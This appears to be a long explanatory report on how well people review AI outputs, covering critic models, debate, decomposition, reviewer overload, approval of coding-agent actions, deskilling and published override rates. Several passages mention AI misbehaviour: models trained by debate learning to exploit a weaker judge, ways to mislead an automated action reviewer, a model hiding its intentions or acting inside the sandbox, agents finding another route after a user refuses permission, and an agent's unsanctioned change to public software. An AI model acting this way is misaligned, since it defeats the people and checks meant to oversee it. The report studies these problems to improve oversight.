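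AI help of this kind is better at exposing a wrong decision than at confirming a correct one. No single transaction can prove that the other 599 are in order, so to confirm a correct decision the caseworker would have to look at all of them.

### A model that criticises

The simplest method uses a *critic*, a model that looks for flaws in another model's work. The critic receives the plumber's bank records and the system's calculation, then lists its objections. One might be that the deposits of £800 on 3 May, 3 June and 3 July came from an account in his own name. The caseworker opens the three entries, confirms the name and removes £2,400 from the plumber's earnings.

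The critic may also invent flaws, so it is useful to the caseworker only if she can test its objections. For example, it might object that the system ignored the cost of the plumber's van when the calculation had already deducted it. Suppose 10 of 100 calculations contain an error, and the critic finds 8 of them but also invents a flaw in 27 of the 90 correct calculations. The caseworker receives 35 objections, of which 8 are real. If she can check them all, she corrects 8 decisions and does no harm, but if she accepts them all because she cannot check them, she also spoils 27 correct decisions.

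In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. They described a trade-off in which a critic set to report more real flaws also tends to invent more false ones. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

### Debate before a human judge

*AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, proposed debates in which two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. In the plumber's case, one model argues that he owes £1,200 and the other that he owes nothing. The second model points out that three of the deposits came from a savings account. The first replies that the account belonged to his business, so the money was earnings. The second then quotes the account's opening form, which names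 him personally. The caseworker started with a dispute about 600 transactions and now has to decide only what one form shows.

Debate should work if a false claim is harder to defend than to attack. The model defending it has to stay consistent with everything in the file, while its opponent needs to find only one weak point. Debate may fail if a false conclusion rests on hundreds of plausible steps and even an equally capable opponent cannot find the bad one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work on a form of debate intended to reduce this problem of "obfuscated arguments".

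Early experiments with debate had mixed results. In a 2022 experiment, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text they could not fully access. A 2023 experiment found that debate beat advice from a single model when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. A 2024 study found that when the debaters had no such extra information, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

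Two later experiments with human judges are more encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims about the disease from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. In the comparison group, where a single AI "consultant" argued for one answer, accuracy went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Among people with mainstream views who heard the consultant, it fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent.

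In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 participants on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each participant chose an answer, read a single debate and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued both sides, taking three turns of up to 100 words for each. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

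Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a consultant left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after. The gain from debate is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because the judges in the debates started below 50 per cent. A debate that only confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by nearly 9 of the 16 points. The COVID-19 result does not have this weakness, because its judges started above 50 per cent and guessing would have lowered their accuracy.

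The consultant was also an unusually bad adviser. Carro and colleagues had it argue for each answer in separate runs, so it defended the false one half the time. The comparison shows that an opponent can limit the damage from a persuasive but wrong adviser, but not that debate beats advice from a model that is usually right and meant to be helpful.

Several judges may do better than one. A weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result of any group method. Discussion was riskier, because in panels of similar judges, a minority gave up a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. The opposite happened in panels of diverse judges.

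Carro and colleagues also tested cheaper AI models as judges, which an office might use in place of a human to save money. The results varied by model. Reading debates raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent. That fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve the group's accuracy.

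Persuasion remains the main weakness of debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, which favours the truth only when those beliefs are correct. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment that trained models through debate, with a weaker AI model as the judge. The models became more accurate at mathematical reasoning, but they also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

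### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant could also show the caseworker what it found without giving its conclusion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain and colleagues tested how much of its work an assistant should show.

Participants in one study judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. The AI assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, gave its reasoning and reached a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. Across 1,918 sentences, the assistant was 87.7 per cent accurate, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences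 where the assistant's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, people were 71.3 per cent accurate and the assistant 60.5 per cent.

Separate groups then checked these difficult sentences while seeing different parts of the assistant's work. People who saw only its search results and quotations, not its verdict, were 79.3 per cent accurate when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3 per cent for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were 64.0 per cent accurate, compared with 61.5 per cent for people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were 86 per cent accurate when the assistant was right, but significantly less accurate than people without help when it was wrong.

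One group saw two complete write-ups that argued for opposite verdicts. Seeing both made no significant difference, either when the assistant's usual verdict was right or when it was wrong, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored them. Unlike the models in Carro's debates, the two sides did not reply to each other. Participants could also search the web, so the write-ups may have had less to add.

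The best arrangement was deferral in which the people who checked the difficult sentences saw the search results and quotations. It was 91.3 per cent accurate and gave about 69 more correct answers than the AI alone. The accuracy figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62 per cent cutoff partly for its good results on the same sentences.

In a later round, after people had gained practice, their unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The quotations no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing the assistant's full work with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An office that tests an assistant on new staff might therefore keep using it after it has started to make them less accurate.

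### Splitting the work

The third method, *decomposition*, breaks a task into parts that a person can check. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a version called iterated amplification in 2018. In the plumber's case, a model might split the calculation into questions about where each deposit came from, which expenses count and which month each payment belongs to. The caseworker reads the names on the deposits, a colleague who knows the rules decides which expenses count, and ordinary software adds up the results.

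Small mistakes can accumulate. If the calculation has 20 parts, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, all 20 will be right only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). The total can be wrong even when every part is correct. For example, two lists might each include the same invoice, and nobody would notice the duplicate if each person checked only one list.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested decomposition in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, as part of a study with 416 people and 3,957 questions. The tasks included spotting deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Gemini divided each task into parts and answered each part several times. When its answers to a part mostly agreed, Gemini filled one in as a suggestion that the person could edit. It left the other parts for the person to answer. Gemini then either combined the answers for the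 person to review or split the unresolved parts further.

Committees of three people were right 62.5 per cent of the time without help and 64.5 per cent with decomposition. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions that Gemini got right when it worked alone, but fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on questions that Gemini got wrong. These comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the difference, but the same pattern would appear if people agreed with the model more often.

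The method was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but it often left them little or nothing to answer. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the parts, and in 86.5 per cent of sessions it filled in all of them, leaving the person a finished answer to approve.

Shi and colleagues also showed people three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a short rationale for each. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, showing the right answer did not help much because people seldom recognised it. On a test about detecting lies, they chose it in only 11 per cent of the cases where they picked one of the candidates.

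### When two models make the same mistake

A critic is less useful if it tends to make the same errors as the system it criticises. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap using φ, a correlation that is 0 when two sources err independently and rises as they make more of the same errors. φ was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, but 0.41 between a model and a committee of people.

The earlier formula for two reviewers who miss the same error applies here too. If both sources are wrong with probability p, it becomes

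P(both wrong) = p² + φ·p·(1 − p)

Both the models and the committees were wrong on a little over a third of the questions, so the example below sets p at 35 per cent. At that rate, the first model gets 350 of 1,000 questions wrong.

| Second source | φ | Questions both get wrong | Share of the first model's errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source with independent errors | 0 | 123 | 35% |
| A committee of people | 0.41 | 216 | 62% |
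| Another model | 0.60 | 259 | 74% |

A second model as accurate as the committee would repeat 43 more of the first model's errors than the committee would. These figures are for sources that answer a question from scratch. A critic that sees the first model's reasoning might notice more flaws or adopt the same mistake. The figures still suggest that an office should test whether its critic catches the errors of the particular system it checks, because a critic that scores well overall could make many of the same errors as that system.

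People and models made different enough mistakes that combining their answers should have helped. The committee was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent, compared with Sonnet's 65.3. But Shi and colleagues found no reliable method for choosing between people and models. Across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, the combined answers scored on average 0.3 points lower than the better source alone. Jain and colleagues had more success with a single kind of task and a confidence score that tracked accuracy fairly well.

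### Checking published research

Experts can find fewer errors with an AI assistant than without one. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 288 researchers into 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to check a published study in economics, political science or psychology. The teams reran the original code to reproduce selected results, searched for coding errors and proposed further tests of the findings.

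Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT however they liked, and the AI-led teams had to have ChatGPT do the work. Members of the AI-led teams passed files to ChatGPT and were told not to read the article, code or data themselves. A coding error counted as major if it could in theory affect the article's claims.

| | People only | People assisted by ChatGPT | Teams led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
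| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as people working without AI but found fewer than half as many major errors. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. Teams can easily tell when they have reproduced a result, because their number matches the one in the article, but they can't tell in the same way when they have found every error, so they can stop looking too early. Across all three groups, teams missed on average about 85 per cent of the errors the organisers already knew about.

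There is only weak evidence that over-reliance on ChatGPT explains the missed errors. Among the assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors, although there were too few teams to be sure. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the assisted researchers may have shifted some of the responsibility to the AI. Those working alone may also have made a special effort because they knew others were observing them.

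The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the 37 per cent figure is a poor guide to what AI can reproduce today without people. The drop in major errors may be more likely to hold with newer models if it came from how people divided their attention, but only repeating the experiment with those models could show whether it does.

### Questions without an agreed answer

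All these methods are hardest to evaluate when experts disagree about the right answer. The caseworker can establish whether the plumber's savings were earnings. But whether the office should demand money back from someone who misunderstood the form is partly a question of values, and a critic or a debate may not reveal any fact that settles it.

AI safety research has many questions like this, such as which of two proposed experiments is more worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models share experienced researchers' preferences. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

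Before the discussions, two researchers choosing between the same two proposals for a prompt agreed only 53 per cent of the time, little better than chance. To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with the preferred answer 77 per cent of the time.

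Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, narrowly better than chance. The other models scored as low as about 41 per cent, and none clearly beat chance.

Some of the models' failures had little to do with research judgement. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so someone who asks a model to compare two options should at least ask twice, with the order reversed the second time. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs it affected.

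The 77 per cent figure measures agreement, not correctness. Each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, about six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. Nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which would have produced useful results. If an AI critic persuaded these researchers to change a fifth of their preferences, the scores alone could not show whether it had corrected or misled them.

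## What happens when output outgrows the reviewers' time and skill?

A caseworker who needs six minutes per case can review 80 cases in an eight-hour day. If the system sends her 400, she has 72 seconds for each. She could instead review 80 properly and approve the other 320 unread. Suppose she catches 40 per cent of the machine's errors in the cases she reviews for six minutes. If she picks her 80 cases at random, she will catch 8 per cent of all the errors on average, so skimming every file catches more only if her catch rate at 72 seconds is above 8 per cent. Deferral, in which the machine sends her only the cases it is least confident about, might catch more errors than either approach if the machine's confidence is a good guide to where its errors are.

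Her managers may not notice that anything has changed if they count only her corrections. If 5 per cent of the machine's outputs are wrong, a day with 80 cases contains 4 errors on average, of which she catches 1.6 and misses 2.4. A day with 400 cases contains 20 errors. If she reviews a random 80 of those cases, she still catches 1.6 errors, but 18.4 now go uncorrected.

A study of patent examiners, cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, provides some evidence of what reviewers do when they have less time. Promotions cut the hours examiners had for each application. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, which were less valid on average. They also had more experience by then, which should have made them better at the job.

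### When the volume keeps growing

*Flow-by-Flow* builds this arithmetic into a general argument. Review can be thorough only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' available time. In the example, V × L is 2,400 minutes and C is 480. One such day does limited harm. The paper's claim is that the shortage can become permanent, at which point review exists only in name. This happens when people remain accountable for errors, when review capacity grows slowly, and when anyone may submit material, so that nothing ties the volume to what reviewers can check.

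Suppose the total load, W = V × L, grows by a fixed proportion g each year while capacity stays the same. The load then overtakes capacity after

t = ln(C/W₀) / ln(1 + g) years

where W₀ is today's load. At 30 per cent growth, an office with twice the capacity it needs has 2.6 years. Doubling its staff again buys another 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95 per cent cut in the load buys only 11.4. Slowing the growth works better, because halving it to 15 per cent nearly doubles the time left. Hiring the same number of extra reviewers every year only delays the crossing. To prevent it, capacity has to grow by at least the same percentage as the load.

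The algebra is sound, but the evidence for steady compound growth is weaker. According to the paper, researchers who adopted large language models produced 23.7 to 89.3 per cent more preprints, and Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. These could be one-off jumps, with output levelling off once most people use the tools. The paper calls its inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and its simulations use assumed growth rates.

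The argument also depends on who can submit. It applies well to patents, court filings and academic papers, because one person with an AI system can produce far more of them than before. It applies less well to a benefits office, where the number of first claims depends mainly on how many people need money. The paper itself excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, and work that a mechanical check can show to be correct.

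Where the caseload is stable, AI can permanently reduce reviewers' workload. Sánchez reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard breast screening, in which two readers examine each scan, or to AI-supported reading. The AI-supported group required 44.2 per cent less reading work, and readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The proportion of healthy women correctly cleared was the same in both groups. If the number of scans grew by 30 per cent a year, reading work would return to its earlier level in 2.2 years, but the number of women due for screening grows much more slowly than that.

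For fields where volume keeps growing, *Flow-by-Flow* proposes a cap on reviewers' weekly hours. The institution would estimate each submission's load by counting things such as pages and patent claims. People who submitted unusually long or numerous documents would have to spend their own time waiting before each extra one could join the queue. In the paper's simulations, this scheme postponed overload by a median of three years compared with only strengthening review, but the advantage disappeared in most simulations if the effect on load wore off within about six years.

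The cap protects the quality of review by making people wait. A patent applicant can tolerate this if the office protects the filing date, but for someone with no income, a long wait may be as bad as a wrongful refusal. A queue is at least visible to everyone, whereas a fall in review time from six minutes to 72 seconds doesn't show in the file.

### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, writing code and running commands, and may ask the user for permission along the way. A single user can therefore receive more requests than they have time to review. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can do little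 damage. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user, and answering them at 30 seconds each would have taken six hours.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve almost all of its permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the approval rate at 93 per cent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97 per cent. These figures alone do not prove rubber-stamping, since most requests are harmless. An automated reviewer at OpenAI approved 713 of 720 sampled actions (99 per cent).

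A test with seeded errors is more informative. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which an AI classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published counts imply the following overlap between the testers' decisions and the classifier's.

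| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a tester had also checked every command the classifier allowed, the two together would have caught 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, because the testers found only about one in twenty of those the classifier missed.

The company was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own code. The published results also omit how often the testers or the classifier rejected safe commands in the study, and a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company conceded then that auto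 mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Review is difficult partly because requests for approval don't always show users what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the request did not make the consequences clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

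Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent submits for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many of these users may have changed their minds about what they wanted, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes. But a plan describes the work in terms users can compare with their intentions, and they see it before the agent has made dozens of smaller requests.

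Experienced users also seem to move from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and intervening (on the loop). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, the longest uninterrupted sessions now exceed 40 minutes. These changes do not necessarily all reflect trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. It also notes that when a user refuses permission, agents often look for another way to do the same thing, which is unhelpful if the user objected to the whole idea and not just to one command.

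Handing approvals to a second AI system leaves the question of who checks that system. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that a person who relies on an unverified checker is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. An organisation can partly answer this objection by testing the checker on deliberately planted errors, which takes far less human time than approving every action. But a good average result would not guarantee that the checker's next decision is correct. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead their automated reviewer, and they warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never looks. People sometimes stop what automated safeguards let through. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a human reviewer who refused an agent's unsanctioned change to a piece of public software.

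### Designing agents around the person who oversees them

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make users worse at overseeing them. The user has her own task to finish, but she must also judge each request, follow a plan that may change, and foresee consequences. The agent produces material faster than she can read it, and its developers have mostly decided what it shows her and when. She approves more with less scrutiny. She also does less of the underlying work herself, which gradually makes her less able to judge it.

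They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and use it in training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which attract less scrutiny. Developers could test this hypothesis by checking whether an agent's style changes as its user tires.

The changes they propose fall into six groups.

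| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | At a high-stakes step, ask the user what assumption her approval rests on |
| Decision design | Let the agent finish a logical unit of work, then show all its changes together |
| Monitoring of the overseer | Track whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same |
| Training and exercises | Have users regularly do the underlying task without AI |
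| Workload and scheduling | Enforce breaks and rotate people between tasks |
| Role design | Keep oversight away from anyone who benefits when the output is approved |

Some of these measures conflict unless an organisation introduces them in the right order. A probing question at each of 720 interruptions would only add to the load, and users can already turn permission checks off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start that way. Extra friction is therefore more likely to work after decision design has reduced the approvals to a few that matter. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining the measures and acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance. Monitoring is also easy to defeat, since a reviewer who knows her managers time her can leave the window open while she does something else.

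They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The evidence from coding agents is mixed on whether people will adapt. Experienced users' readiness to interrupt suggests that people learn something about when to step in, but the testers' falling catch rate shows that attention declines within a single session, and practice may not prevent that.

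### Checking an analysis by doing it again

Some problems of review would remain even if reviewers had more time. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) describe a dilemma for police forces that use general-purpose AI (systems built on large language models) to summarise documents or assess cases. To find an error in the system's analysis, a reviewer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case she did not need the system, or work it out herself, which is the job the system was supposed to save her.

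Suppose an analyst spends four hours reading 40 witness statements and one hour summarising them. An automated system produces a summary in a minute. She could check each sentence against the statement it cites in perhaps 20 minutes, which would expose invented facts and misquotations. But if the summary leaves out the one witness who saw a second car, this check won't reveal the omission. To rule out such omissions, she has to read all 40 statements, so the system saves her at most the hour of writing.

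The usual reply is that some results take less work to check than to produce, such as a factorisation or a computer-checked proof. This is true when the reviewer can state beforehand what conditions a correct result must meet, and can test for them without repeating the work. A caseworker can confirm that a payment matches a published rate, or that a document the system found is the one she asked for. The reply is much weaker for summaries and risk assessments, whose quality depends on what they include and how much weight each part gets.

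Software falls somewhere in between. Automated tests can run in seconds, but Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study in which AI-written code often passed its tests and was still unfit for use. Today's models write better code than the models in that study, but tests still cover only what somebody thought to test. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research in which developers who found an agent's code hard to review sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct.

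Relins and Birks also exempt from this dilemma purpose-built tools that give a score or a classification, because there the reviewer adds context instead of repeating the analysis. The breast-screening result fits that exemption. An organisation can also estimate how often its system is wrong without redoing all the work. A police force with 2,000 summaries could have analysts redo 100 chosen at random and still save most of the analysts' time. If 8 were seriously wrong, the force could estimate the rate of serious errors at 8 per cent, with a margin of error from about 4 to 15 per cent.

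That would help the force decide whether to keep using the system, but about 150 faulty summaries would remain among the 1,900 that nobody had redone. The force would also have to decide what counts as seriously wrong when two competent analysts might emphasise different things. Relins and Birks regard the lack of a settled standard as the deeper problem. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers develop ways to evaluate it for particular policing tasks.

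### Losing the skill to check

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. Operators get less practice when a machine handles the routine work, yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when skill matters most. If reviewers lose skill in the same way, an organisation's reviewers could become unable to catch errors they would once have caught.

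The best clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Sánchez reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had begun using such a system routinely. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent before they began using the system to 22.4 per cent afterwards. Differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some of the fall.

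Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a later trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

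| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. Their apparent gain after its removal almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual endoscopists. After that adjustment, their odds of finding a polyp without the AI were 1.03 times what they had been at the start, with a margin of error from 0.79 to 1.34. For the experienced group, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The fall Budzyń's team observed corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just below both ranges. The Norwegian trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a loss that large, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

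The two studies are not strictly comparable, because one counted adenomas and the other counted polyps above a certain size. The Norwegian trial also had no group that worked without AI throughout, and three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Early exposure to AI may even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees taught with AI detection later did better colonoscopies, but their retrospective study included only six endoscopists.

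All of these doctors kept practising while the AI was on. They handled the instrument and watched the whole examination while the system marked the image. A caseworker who reads only finished summaries gets much less practice, so she might lose more skill than the endoscopists did. Mitchell and colleagues cite several studies of declining skill and attention among people who use AI, but most concern performing a task, and few directly measure how well people catch a machine's errors after months of reviewing its output.

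The regular unaided work that Mitchell and colleagues recommend would take time from an office already short of it. If the caseworker spent one day in 20 deciding cases without the system, the office would lose up to 5 per cent of her reviewing time. But it could then compare her unaided decisions from year to year and find out whether she could still do the work she was checking.

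## What do systems in use show about how often people overrule machines?

Few organisations publish how often their staff overrule an automated system, and the published rates vary widely. Counsellors in Polish job centres changed about one automated result in 170. Child-protection staff in Pennsylvania overruled a third of their system's strongest recommendations. These rates alone don't show which group reviewed better, because that depends on which results were wrong.

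### Where staff rarely change the result

In 2014 Poland's labour ministry introduced a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, by their supposed chances of finding work. About a third ended up in the third profile, which excluded them from most kinds of help. The system scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other 16 after an interview. The counsellor could then change the profile.

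Counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, according to a 2015 ministry letter that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The share of counsellors who had changed at least one profile was 49.3 per cent. The two figures are compatible because job centres had an average of 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, so a counsellor would change only one or two profiles at that rate.

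Anyone who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a reminder that it recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2015, 69 per cent of the interviews took four minutes or less, which allowed at most about 15 seconds for each answer the counsellor had to enter. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that research on over-reliance has concentrated on reviewers' cognitive limits and neglected working conditions like these.

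The 0.58 per cent understates the counsellors' influence, because they also decided how to record people's answers. A question about what made it difficult to take up work had 22 possible answers, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor described choosing "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was having no address, and a lack of job-seeking skills for someone whose problem was hygiene. These choices could affect the score but did not count as changes of profile.

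The ministry defended the system as an objective and consistent replacement for the subjective judgement of local staff, but in an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament should have decided what data could be used, and the government withdrew the system the following year.

Reviewers at the American health insurer Cigna apparently worked much faster. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by the news organisation ProPublica, described a computer system that checked whether the diagnosis on a claim matched the test or treatment. Company doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an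 average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the system was a simple sorting tool that didn't use AI and sped up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody went without care because patients had already been treated. This reply addresses the effects of the refusals, and Cigna may be right that most of them were correct. But a doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the matching rule must have decided these claims.

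### Reviewing only the promising candidates

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found a more selective kind of rubber-stamping in recruitment. Its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on evidence it gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers used automated tools to score application forms, interview answers and psychometric tests.

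Most of the employers said that these tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand. The regulator concluded that many of these employers were probably making solely automated decisions. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, gives the example of a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. As a result, the red candidates effectively get no human review, although the successful ones do.

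In the ICO's *Key findings*, one company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 places on its apprentice and graduate schemes, so reading each for five minutes would take more than 800 hours. Employers also reported benefits from automation, including faster hiring and better staff retention.

The employers volunteered to take part, so they may not be typical. The ICO did not audit them or study what happened to candidates, so its report cannot show how many of the rejected candidates deserved an interview. The report names neither the employers nor the tools. In a news release on the findings, *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), the ICO called on businesses to review their use of automated decisions in recruitment.

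Surveys that ask organisations about their own checking are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research on organisations that have adopted AI. Of these, 84 per cent said they checked automated outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. The research covered many uses of AI besides recruitment, so it doesn't contradict the regulator's recruitment report. But most of the employers in that report would presumably also have said that they checked outputs.

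Over-reliance is even harder to judge when the records are secret. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) concerns Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and without them outsiders cannot establish who examined the target or what they saw.

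### Where staff often overrule the machine

Since August 2016, staff who answer child-protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to send an investigator. During the period studied, the system labelled the highest-risk calls as mandatory investigations, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down. For some time, a software fault fed wrong inputs into the scores, often returning zero where a family had a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how workers responded to wrong scores. They calculated the correct scores and examined decisions up to December 2017.

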